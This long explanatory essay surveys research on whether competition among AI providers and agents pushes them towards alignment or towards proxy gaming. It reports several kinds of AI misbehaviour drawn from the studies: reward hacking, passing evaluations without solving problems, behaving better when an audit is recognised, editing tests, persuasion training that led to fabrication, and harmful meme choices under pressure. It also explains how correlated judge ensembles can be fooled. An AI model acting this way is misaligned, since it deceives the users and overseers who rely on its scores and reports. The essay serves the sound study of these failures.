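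Collina and colleagues also simulated the game in which the user picks one provider, with up to six providers and small tables of utilities. Each provider began with the advice it would give as a monopolist. Providers that the user hadn't chosen then took turns offering new advice, which had to be better for both themselves and the user. In every case the user got at least what the theorem guarantees, and usually more. In a few cases she got exactly the guaranteed minimum, so the 2ε loss does sometimes occur. According to the abstract of the conference version of *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, competition reliably helped when the convex hull condition held but "does not always when it fails".

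One of the invented tables shows how much providers can lose from competition. It has three states, assumed here to be equally likely, and a safe action that gives the user 0.78 and all five providers 0.70. In each state, a different action would give the user 0.92, a different provider 0.95 and the other four 0.10. Providers keep offering the user more than their rivals do until the user gets 0.92 in every state. Three of the providers then average 0.38 and the other two 0.10. The user benefits even though the condition fails badly in this table, but the providers would all do much better if they agreed to recommend the safe action. A Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from changing alone, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover such an agreement.

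### One model for everyone or one for each user

The theorem assumes a single user, but a real provider serves many people who want different things. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extended it to many users in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* and found that the result depends on whether providers can treat users differently.

If each provider can offer each user a separate conversation rule, competition for one user doesn't affect the others. The guarantee then holds for every user under a condition similar to the original. Each provider's utility must be roughly a sum of separate parts, one for each user's action, and each user's utility must be roughly a non-negative combination of the parts that concern her. Her benchmark is now a perfectly aligned model that knows only what all the relevant providers know.

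If every user gets the same model, the market can fail completely under the same condition. For example, a market might have two providers and two users. The first provider gets 1/3 if user 1 makes the right choice and 2/3 if user 2 does nothing. The second provider has the same preferences with the users swapped. Each user gets 1 for the right choice and 0.05 for doing nothing, and there are 100 options, so guessing is worth only 0.01. If neither model reveals anything, both users do nothing and each provider gets 2/3. A provider that released an informative model would inform both users and get only 1/3, so neither provider does. With personalized models, the first provider would help user 1 and the second would help user 2, and both users would get 1.

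A single public model can still serve everyone under a stronger condition, in which each relevant provider's utility is roughly a non-negative combination of the users' utilities and the provider can reveal all it knows. Adding a user can break this guarantee. In one example from the follow-up, a provider tells its only user everything, and her utility is 1. A second user then arrives whom the provider would rather keep uninformed, so it tells neither user anything, and the first user's utility falls to 2/3. New users can't lower existing users' utility this way when models are personalized.

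The follow-up also tested both conditions on the opinion surveys, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Combinations of more models approximated the groups' answers better, though some groups remained harder to match, such as people who described themselves as very conservative. The fitting error was 30% to 40% larger for the stronger condition than for the weaker one.

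However, personalization makes it harder for users to choose a model. Public benchmarks can compare models that treat everyone alike, but they can't measure what a tailored model will do for a particular person. The theorem assumes that each user knows the rules on offer to her and picks the best one. A user who can't do that may be easier to exploit with a tailored model than with a public one.

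### Do customers push developers towards alignment?

A less formal argument is that unreliable models lose customers. A company that gives an agent access to its files wants one that won't delete them, so a developer that makes its models more trustworthy should win business. *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, argues that the pressure to release new models has also given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. His evidence is that scores from Petri, an automated auditor that tries to provoke deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour, improved substantially during 2025 for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

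The improvement is encouraging, but the scores don't show that customers caused it. Research progress or developers' own safety concerns could have produced the same trend. Rinehart calls xAI "a different story altogether", although it sells in the same market. In December 2026, Gray Swan's tests still showed a large gap between xAI and OpenAI. A gap that wide should be hard to sustain if customers were strongly punishing unreliable models.

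The audit score is also a proxy. Rinehart quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, as welcoming an alignment metric "to hill-climb on", which means making changes that raise the score step by step. This optimization pressure could also reward a model for recognising an audit. Rinehart warns that the trend may not continue as models become more capable.

Prices could restrain gaming even if customers never compare models. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which firms hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent cares about its firm's profit but also about a proxy score, and it can divert capacity to raising that score, for example by passing an evaluation without solving the problem. When many agents do this, useful AI work becomes scarce. Firms then want fewer workers, wages fall, and each remaining unit of useful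 AI work brings in more profit, which gives the agents a reason to divert less.

In Pinter's model, an agent that diverts anything keeps diverting until the expected profit from one more unit of useful work equals ψ/(b₀ + b), the extra proxy score from diverting that unit instead. The amount diverted is b, and ψ and b₀ are constants that describe how rewarding the proxy is. Suppose ψ is 10 and b₀ is 1. If useful work earns 2 per unit, the agent diverts 4 units. If scarcity raises the return to 2.5, it diverts only 3.

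But Pinter also assumes that diversion raises the chance of a disaster that would destroy part of every firm's income without changing the proxy scores. If agents expect to lose 20% of profits this way, the return of 2.5 is worth only 2 to them, and diversion goes back up to 4. The economy can settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers implied a single outcome with fairly little diversion. This is weak evidence because it rests on the models' guesses.

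Pinter also considers one controller that directs the AI agents of many firms. Unlike a small agent, it takes into account that diversion lowers its firms' wage bill, which encourages diversion, and makes disasters more likely, which discourages it. Dividing control among more agents could therefore increase or reduce gaming. In all these cases, prices restrain only agents that care about profit.

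### What the guarantee needs from providers and users

The convex hull theorem describes an equilibrium, so providers must predict how rivals and users will respond to a new model, which is easier when they know everyone's interests. The user also needs to know these interests if she has to interpret advice from a model without a track record, but not if she can observe how each model behaves over many cases. A doctor who knows that maker A sponsors a model can discount its recommendation of drug A, whereas a hidden sponsor could mislead her. Hidden interests also make it impossible to check whether ε is small. Collina and colleagues leave open how anyone could audit a real market to check this.

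Providers must also keep to the rules they announce. If a developer changes its model after the trial, or the model behaves better when it recognises a trial, the user doesn't get what she tested. The second problem may already exist, judging by peralice's experiment with Fable 5.2.

The argument also requires that the providers not collude. An agreement to withhold information is hard to sustain if any outsider with the right interests can release an honest model, but few companies can afford to build a frontier model. Whether AI agents would collude without being told to is a separate question.

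The most demanding requirement is that the user can judge outcomes. In the third version of the theorem, she picks the provider that gives her the highest expected utility. If she picks by a proxy instead, the same proof applies to the proxy. Suppose the doctor compares models by how patients feel after a week. If the makers' interests average out to that measure, competition will give her nearly the best possible one-week reports, whatever happens to the patients a year later. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out proxy gaming when users can see only the proxy.

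## The case that competition makes proxy gaming worse

Critics argue that when buyers can see only a proxy, competition favours gaming. The agents with the highest scores win customers, funding or jobs, and agents that forgo gaming to do honest work lose them. After enough rounds, most survivors use methods that score well on the proxy, even if nobody intended this. An honest agent can't prevent this by refusing to change, because a less careful one will take its place.

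### Selection without intent

Universities want true findings, but they often hire scientists by how much they have published. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) simulated 100 laboratories competing under this rule. One in ten of the hypotheses that a lab tests is true. A lab detects a true hypothesis 80% of the time and can always publish a positive result on a new hypothesis, but never a negative one. Its effort, e, determines how often it mistakes a false hypothesis for a true one:

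false-positive rate = 0.8 / (1 + 0.2e)

Effort also takes time. In each step of the simulation, a lab with effort e starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e. A careful lab with an effort of 75 has a false-positive rate of 5% and starts a study in 62.5% of steps. A careless lab with an effort of 15 has a false-positive rate of 20% and starts one in 76.5% of steps. Over 1,000 steps, the careless lab publishes 2.5 times as many findings as the careful lab, with about 61 true and 138 false findings compared with about 50 true and 28 false.

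At the end of each step, one of the older labs closes. The most successful of ten randomly chosen labs then founds a new one, which inherits its methods with small random changes. In the simulations, effort fell towards its minimum of 1, even though no lab ever changed its own methods to get ahead. A lab at the minimum accepts two thirds of the false hypotheses it tests, and 88% of its findings are false.

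Smaldino and McElreath also looked for signs of this in 44 reviews, published between 1960 and 2011, of studies in the social and behavioural sciences. On average, the studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this didn't improve over the period, although methodologists had been complaining about the problem since 1962. The pattern fits the model but doesn't show that selection was the cause, since researchers may have deliberately chosen weak methods to help their careers.

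### Competition as a search

The laboratories show how limited agents can together form a powerful optimizer. Each lab uses one set of methods for its whole life, so it hardly searches for better ones. But the population replaces one lab at each step for a million steps, and it keeps copying the labs that publish most.

The same is true of a single round. In the bell-curve example, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates had an average error of 1.77, whether one agent or 100 produced them. If ten agents each try ten candidates and submit the highest-scoring one, and the buyer picks one of the ten submissions at random, the average error falls to 1.09. It falls because the chosen candidate had the highest score among only ten candidates, not 100.

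The winner's real quality also falls from 1.77 to 1.09, so choosing at random hurts the buyer when errors are this mild, though it helps when they are severe. In the earlier example of a grader with a rare bug, the highest-scoring of 10,000 candidates had an average quality of 0.5. If 1,000 agents each try ten candidates and the buyer picks one of their submissions at random, the average is about 0.9.

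The buyer in the bell-curve example can do better still by scoring the ten submissions again, with a new error of the same size that is independent of the first. Picking the highest new score gives an average quality of about 1.9. Dividing the search therefore reduces gaming only if the buyer doesn't use the same proxy to make the final choice.

Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, used a later version of the laboratory model to compare funders who gave grants to the most published applicants with funders who chose applicants by lot. The lottery slowed the decline in the quality of methods, but the long-run result was no better, because the most published labs still founded the new ones and so selection on the proxy, publication count, continued.

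A lottery that excluded careless labs worked much better. Barring only labs with a false-positive rate of 30% or more reduced the share of false findings by 60% in many cases. However, the funders in the simulation knew each lab's true false-positive rate. Real funders would have to estimate it, and Smaldino and colleagues warn that labs could learn to game an automated test of rigour too.

### Agents that care about the target

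The simulated labs have no interest in whether their findings are true. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, gave 100 simulated agents a wish to serve the target as well as a wish to win. Each agent puts some effort e into a practice, which is a way of working that lies at an angle θ from pure pursuit of the proxy. The angle γ between the proxy and the target measures how badly the proxy represents the target. The agent then produces

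proxy value = e cos θ  
target value = e cos(γ − θ)

If the angle γ between the proxy and the target is 45°, an agent that aims straight at the proxy with an effort of 10 produces 10 units of proxy value and 7.1 of target value. An agent that aims straight at the target with the same effort produces 7.1 units of proxy value and 10 of target value. To match its rival's proxy score, the second agent must raise its effort to 14.1. The cost of effort rises with the square of effort, so the second agent's cost is then twice its rival's. If γ is more than 90°, effort aimed straight at the proxy reduces target value.

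In each round, the agents with the lowest proxy scores lose, and the share who lose is fixed. Losers may drop out, and the newcomers who replace them copy a winner's practice with a small random change. With γ at 45°, the agents served the target best over the first 100 rounds when about 60% of them lost each time. When fewer lost, agents had less reason to work hard. When more lost, many gave up, and those who cared most about serving the target tended to give up first, even if they were talented.

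Over 10,000 rounds, practices drifted towards the proxy until the agents' concern for the target stopped the drift. Agents that drifted further contributed so little to the target that they lost the motivation to work hard enough to survive. By then, the optimal share of losers had fallen to about 20%. Braganza calls the final state "lock-in" because agents who value the target and know they contribute little to it still can't escape the competition.

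Braganza's model therefore supports moderate competition when the proxy is reasonably good and agents care about the target. If they don't care, selection shifts their practices entirely toward the proxy. So AI agents would resist that pressure only if their training had made them really care about the target.

Competition can also favour honest work if that work raises the score. In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2020) changed the laboratory model so that a lab's effort also helped it choose better hypotheses. The share of a lab's hypotheses that were true was 1% with minimal effort and approached 25% with great effort. Competition then increased effort and kept false positives close to the lowest rate the methods allowed. But when 25% of every lab's hypotheses were true without any effort, standards collapsed as before, because care no longer gave a lab more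 publishable results.

Even in the favourable case, a field that started out careless enough would stay careless. A buyer of AI services faces a similar choice of incentives. For instance, scoring coding agents on hidden tests favours careful work over copied answers, at least until the agents learn what the tests contain.

### Training language models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked for the same effect in language models. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts about the news. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions, and 20 voters simulated by GPT-4o-mini each chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the voters' comments.

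El and Zou tested the trained models on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories for each task, and used GPT-4o to check the results for misbehaviour. The table gives results for the second method, which generally won more votes. An untrained model competing against itself would win 50% of the time.

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: win rate | 50.0% | 50.5% | 50.0% | 55.9% |
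| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: win rate | 50.0% | 53.0% | 50.0% | 54.9% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Social media: win rate | 50.0% | 57.5% | 50.0% | 52.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

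Misbehaviour increased in nine of the ten comparisons, but most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The most striking figure in the abstract, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is an increase from about 17 to 49 of Qwen's 1,024 social media posts. One of its posts said that a bombing had killed 80 people, when the article said at least 78. Qwen's 39.6% increase in sales misrepresentation amounts to about four more pitches in 1,024.

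Winning and misbehaving also did not always increase together. Llama's disinformation on social media fell by 28.9% while the model won more votes. Qwen misrepresented products more often but hardly won more sales, so part of the change in behavior may be a side effect of the training. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

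More importantly, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of competition. Both "competitors" were samples from the same model, and El and Zou kept the better of the two. A single writer who produced two drafts and kept the more popular one would get the same training. The experiment has no comparison with a single optimizer under equal pressure, so it shows what can happen when developers optimize a model for an audience, with or without rivals.

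A later experiment suggests that proxy gaming doesn't require rivals. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small Qwen models to act as a prosecutor in historical London trials, with no opposing lawyer. The reward depended almost entirely on how far the model moved a simulated juror towards conviction. When the juror was hard to convince, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six after 100 training steps. Honest techniques such as logical argument were also associated with greater persuasion, but the reward didn't distinguish them from fabrication.

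The prosecutor also used false information more often after training against a stubborn juror than against a neutral one. A rival might have a similar effect by making the audience harder to persuade, but Wei and colleagues didn't test this.

Competition also adds the threat of elimination. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose internet memes to post for votes. Some of the memes were harmful, such as those containing slurs or false claims about a public figure. When the models had to reach a financial target to stay in the game, all ten chose harmful memes more often, by 14.8 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39% to 61%. The increase came mainly from the elimination rule and began in the first round, before the models had lost anything.

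Yet when agents competed in tournaments, the more ethical ones finished higher overall. The designers had given harmful memes the largest potential reward in 70% of cases, but moderators removed 30% of them. So the threat of elimination made the agents behave worse even though the better-behaved ones did better. This contradicts the selection argument's assumption that whoever cuts corners will win, and it shows that agents may cut corners even when doing so is a poor way to compete.

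### Failures that need several agents

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019; first version 2018) lists five kinds of failure that can't occur with a single agent.

- Accidental steering happens when agents together push a system into a state that none of them anticipated. For example, each of several fishing fleets may take a catch that its own waters could sustain, while the total catch destroys a shared fish population.
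- Coordination failure happens when agents with compatible goals get in each other's way. Research groups may all benefit from one another's work, yet spend so much effort competing for grants that less research gets done.
- Adversarial optimization happens when one agent exploits gaps in another's understanding. The energy company Enron could raise electricity prices by timing maintenance to suit the known rules of an automated market.
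- Input spoofing and filtering means feeding another agent false evidence or hiding true evidence, for example by posting fake reviews.
- Goal co-option means taking control of the system on which another agent runs or relies, and then changing its reward or its output.

Accidental steering is the most direct problem for a proposal that relies on bounded agents. Suppose a proxy tracks the target until agents have raised it by 15 units, and further increases do harm. Ten agents that can each add only 2 units would each be harmless alone, but together they add 20. Manheim classifies Smaldino and McElreath's labs and an earlier version of Braganza's model as accidental steering. A unified optimizer could at least monitor the total, although it might misjudge where the harm begins.

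Limiting how hard each agent optimizes can stop it from accidentally going too far by itself. But Manheim points out that it doesn't protect the agent from others that exploit it, or prevent failures that arise from their interaction. For example, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until a biology textbook was priced at tens of millions of dollars. Manheim shows how such failures can happen, mostly through simplified models and examples, but not how often they happen or whether they outweigh the failures of a single agent.

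Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described a much larger failure in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, companies adopt AI to manage their staff because those that don't will fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another and produce so many cheap goods that regulators struggle to show that the companies are doing harm. Production has been a useful proxy for human welfare, but the companies keep pursuing it after more production stops making people better off. Eventually they use up resources that people need to survive.

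Critch retells the story with engineers replaced before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves instead of losing their role. The outcome is the same each time, which Critch uses to argue that some processes continue no matter which agents carry out the steps. If one company slows down, competitors take over its business, so shutting it down or aligning its AI may achieve little. Critch recommends reducing competitive pressure and building more cooperative ways for companies to interact, as well as aligning individual systems.

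One objection is that a company whose AI really served its owners could be just as automated and efficient as the others. The owners also need air and water, so a well-aligned AI should help them prevent the disaster, perhaps by negotiating limits with other companies. In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, Richard Ngo says that nobody has yet given a compelling explanation of why interactions among many aligned AIs would be catastrophic. The disagreement is about whether the owners could agree on limits and enforce them in time. An aligned AI's advice would help, but an owner who was the only one to follow it could still lose business to the others.

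### Rivals as inspectors

Defenders of competition can reply that rivals have a reason to expose gaming. A company may win a competitor's customers by showing that the competitor's coding agent edits the tests it is supposed to pass. A unified optimizer has no rival looking for gaming.

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, labs could repeat one another's studies. A lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing it. When half of all studies were replications, the labs' effort fell more slowly but still ended near the minimum.

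Even when the penalties make cheats do worse on average, cheats can still get the top scores. Suppose 100 companies game a proxy and rivals expose 90 of them. The average cheat does badly, but the ten that escape may still outscore every honest company, and buyers who choose the highest scorer will then choose a cheat. Smaldino and McElreath found the same pattern when they compared careful and careless labs directly. With enough replication, careful labs could do better on average, but the best results still went to careless labs that had escaped detection. Exposure would work better if buyers chose among all the companies that passed inspection instead of rewarding the top score so heavily.

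Competitors can also game the checks. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the model and found a coding error in the version that let labs evolve how often they replicated others' work. The original conclusion still held after the error was corrected, but labs now went through a period of doing almost nothing but replications. This didn't protect standards, because labs could always publish a replication and were rewarded most for doing them carelessly. Once effort had fallen far enough, careless new studies were rewarded more, and labs returned to those.

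A rival may also gain more by copying a trick than by exposing it. If a company discovers that a competitor has found a trick that raises its benchmark score, it can remove the competitor's advantage by exposing the trick or by using it too, and using it doesn't require proving an accusation. Exposure is more attractive when the company can't or won't copy the trick and buyers believe its evidence. Buyers have reason to be sceptical, since a company can also profit from accusing an honest competitor. They therefore need the accusation checked by someone who doesn't share the accuser's interests or make the same mistakes as the original judge.

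## Whether many judges make different mistakes

A buyer who can't check work personally can ask several judges instead of one. If the judges make different mistakes, a trick that works on one will usually fail on the rest, so an answer has to fool all of them to get a high score. In AI development, the judges are mostly AI systems too. Some are reward models, which learn to score answers from people's choices between pairs of answers. Others are general language models told to grade an answer or pick the better of two. A group of judges that produces one combined score or decision is called an ensemble.

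### Combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning several scores into one. The mean rule averages them. The worst-case rule takes the lowest. The uncertainty-penalised rule takes the average and subtracts a multiple of the scores' variance, which marks down any answer that the judges disagree about. Five judges might score three answers like this, with half the variance subtracted in the last column:

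| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 6 | 5 | 5.8 |
| Fools one judge | 4, 4, 4, 4, 19 | 7 | 4 | −11 |
| Fools all five | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The mean rule ranks the second answer above the ordinary one, because one enormous score outweighs four low ones. The other two rules rank it below the ordinary one. But all three rules rank the third answer first.

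Coste and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judgement so that they could measure gaming, and trained much smaller reward models on its preferences. Each ensemble had five small models with the same training data and different random seeds. In some tests they also flipped a quarter of the training labels at random, since human raters disagree about that often. They then picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers. Measured by the large model's scores, ensembles beat single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. Quality never fell as they searched more answers under the worst-case and uncertainty-penalised rules, but it fell under the mean rule when the labels were noisy.

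These results are good, but random label flips are an easy problem for an ensemble because they contain no systematic mistake for every member to learn.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, included tests with real human preferences and got more mixed results. They ran pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from general text, five times with different random seeds. They then fine-tuned each model on the task five times, which gave 25 reward models to combine. For summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model scored the summary chosen by a single reward model above an ordinary one 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% for one whose members also differed in pretraining.

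Some gaming worked against every reward model in the ensemble. After training against the ensemble, an assistant wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with roughly 8% of the answers in the human preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied twice as much text. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries instead became shorter and dropped numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes answers far from anything in the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

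Newer designs have reduced the problem but not removed it. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, trained a reward model with eight specialised parts, then merged the parts into one. The merged model generally did better than four-member ensembles under all three rules, but the quality of the resulting answers still peaked and then declined.

### How much correlated judges are worth

A formula from survey statistics gives the value of adding judges. Suppose there are J judges, each judge's error has variance σ², and the correlation between two judges' errors averages ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors consists of J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by J² gives

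variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With independent judges, ρ is 0 and the variance is just σ²/J. The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges that would give the same variance as the real panel:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

As J grows, the variance falls towards ρσ² and the effective number of judges rises towards 1/ρ. A panel with a correlation of 0.5 therefore never reduces the variance more than two independent judges would, however many members it has.

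In the earlier bell-curve example, σ² is 1 and a buyer picks the highest-scoring of 100 candidates. Averaging more judges' scores changes the winner's quality, and how much its score overstates that quality, as follows.

| Panel | Effective number | Winner's quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Ten independent judges | 10 | 2.39 | 0.24 |
| Ten judges, correlation 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.01 | 1.11 |
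| Unlimited judges, correlation 0.5 | 2 | 2.05 | 1.02 |

Ten independent judges come close to the 2.51 a perfect judge would achieve. Ten correlated judges close only about a third of the gap between a single judge and a perfect one, and a million more would add only 0.04.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a paper from August, worked out what this means for a buyer who searches harder. Let v be the variance of the average error and K the number of candidates. On average, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most

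√(2v × ln K)

plus any error that is the same for every candidate, which can't affect the choice. The winner's quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice the square-root term. In the example with ten correlated judges, v is 0.55 and the limit is 2.25, about double the actual overstatement of 1.11.

The limit grows slowly, rising by 41% when the number of candidates goes from 100 to 10,000. To cancel that increase, the buyer would have to double the effective number of judges, from 1.8 to 3.6, which is impossible if the new judges are as correlated as the old ones.

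The result also depends on errors being light-tailed, so it doesn't protect against problems like the rare grader bug. And it can fail during long training, which may steer a model towards answers the judges haven't been calibrated on.

### Agreement hides a shared error

It is tempting to treat disagreement among judges as a warning and agreement as reassurance. The uncertainty-penalised rule does exactly this. Afrin and Shihab show why it can mislead. If the judges have no individual biases on a given question, the average spread of their scores around the panel's mean is

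σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

The spread among the judges and the variance of their average error add up to exactly σ², the error variance of each judge. So when each judge's accuracy stays fixed, the average is less accurate when the judges agree more. If σ² is 1, ten independent judges have a spread of 0.90, and their average error has a variance of 0.10. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the spread falls to 0.09 and the variance rises to 0.91.

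A cleverer calculation on the scores can't find the error that the judges share either. Suppose ten judges all give an essay 8 out of 10. It may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and have a confident tone that adds three points to every judge's score. The scores are identical in both cases. Afrin and Shihab's general proof works the same way. Subtracting any pattern from the answers' true quality and adding it to every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged.

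Someone therefore has to bring in information from outside the panel, such as a known correct answer. If this outside check is noisy, its errors look like an error that all the judges share. In one of Afrin and Shihab's simulations, the true variance of the average error was 0.625, but comparing the judges with one noisy check gave an estimate of 1.63. Using two checks lowered the estimate to 0.62, because the checks' errors were independent of each other and of the judges' errors.

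Independent checks are hard to find for open-ended work. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models that came from different families and were not on the panel. The models' rankings of answers had a correlation of 0.42 on school maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended questions, where the two checks tended, if anything, to favour opposite answers.

Their experiments with real judges fit the theory. The judges were small reward models, and a separate reward model stood in for true quality. Four judges from three model families counted as about 1.5. With 32 candidates per question, going from one judge to four cut the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one text generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. The shortfall in quality improved much less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. (The figure of 1.5 could be too low, since noise in the stand-in counts as shared error, or too high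 if the stand-in has the same blind spots as the judges.)

A second test avoided the stand-in by using maths problems with known answers. At least one of the 32 candidates was correct for about 37% of the test problems, but a panel of five judges picked a correct one for only 10% of them. That was 2.8 percentage points better than the average for single judges. None of the more elaborate rules, including the worst-case and uncertainty-penalised ones, clearly beat the plain mean. Only 3% of the generator's answers were correct, so better models might give different results.

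### A blind spot that five judges passed on

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) show how a shared error can affect a model in training. They trained small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A model earned 1 point if the judge accepted its answer, 0 if the judge rejected it, and 0.5 if it didn't answer.

The judges were other small models with no answer key. Lenient judges accepted too many wrong answers, so Yue and Vance made them stricter, until they accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. At that setting, the judges tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states. One judge gave Rome a 96% chance of being the right answer for the Roman Republic, which was below the 98% cut-off.

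Only twelve of the 750 training questions were about former capitals that the model, Llama-3.1-8B, already knew. After training in which one judge rejected eleven of those twelve answers, Llama answered "I don't know" for 98% of the former capitals it had known, on questions it had not seen in training. Nearly all the right answers came back when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", so Llama hadn't forgotten them.

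To check the cause, they copied another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers. Llama then refused 31% of the unseen capitals when the grader rejected none of the twelve, 85% when it rejected four and 97% when it rejected all twelve.

A majority vote of five judges didn't help. It still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the trained models then refused at least 85% of the capitals. When one of four judges from different laboratories rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. The usual statistics, overall accuracy and the overall rate of "I don't know", didn't reveal the loss because they were similar to those of a model facing random rejections.

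Training against an answer key led to the loss of at most 2% of the capitals. So in this case, the outside check that Afrin and Shihab call for would have worked, and five opinions were about as good as one.

### How often models from different companies err alike

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even models that err independently would agree more often than random choice predicts. But a few pairs agreed far more often than average. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave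 the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how many independent judges a panel with such overlaps is equivalent to. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority opinion of 100 people served as the right answer. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The panel reached 72.0%, and its best member alone reached 71.8%.

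When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The ambiguity of many sentence pairs doesn't fully explain this, because the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Weighting the votes more cleverly closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

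The figure is even higher for forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that forecast the outcomes of 568 questions. At that correlation, the three forecasters are worth 1.2 independent ones. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising outcome makes everyone wrong together, but the typical range among human forecasters is only 0.1 to 0.3.

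The effective number comes from comparing judges two at a time, so it can miss how often they all fail together. If three judges are each wrong half the time, and no two judges' errors are correlated, all three could be wrong at once in a quarter of cases or never. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition maths problems. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of problems, more than twice the 2.3% that the pairwise correlations predicted. The 5.2% figure is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems.

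Mistakes that judges share matter more under optimization pressure than their frequency in ordinary cases suggests. If a few answers would fool every judge, a hard enough search will tend to find them.

### Do more capable models err more alike?

Several studies suggest that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that such models agreed more often when they were wrong, even after accounting for shared companies and similar sizes. On one leaderboard, raising the accuracy of one model in a pair by one standard deviation was associated with 5.5 percentage points more agreement, compared with 2.2 points for sharing a company.

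Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two models agree beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. On their scale, 0 means no more agreement than between independent models, and 1 means complete agreement. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions didn't seem to explain this, since similarity was only slightly higher on them.

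*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) has the strongest recent figures. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their error correlation was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. These three made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

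*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports some evidence on the other side. On 62 tasks, the deviations of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of just 0.12, while the weaker models' deviations had an average correlation of 0.90. One pair of models can't overturn a trend across 130, but the result suggests that leading models don't necessarily make similar mistakes on every kind of task.

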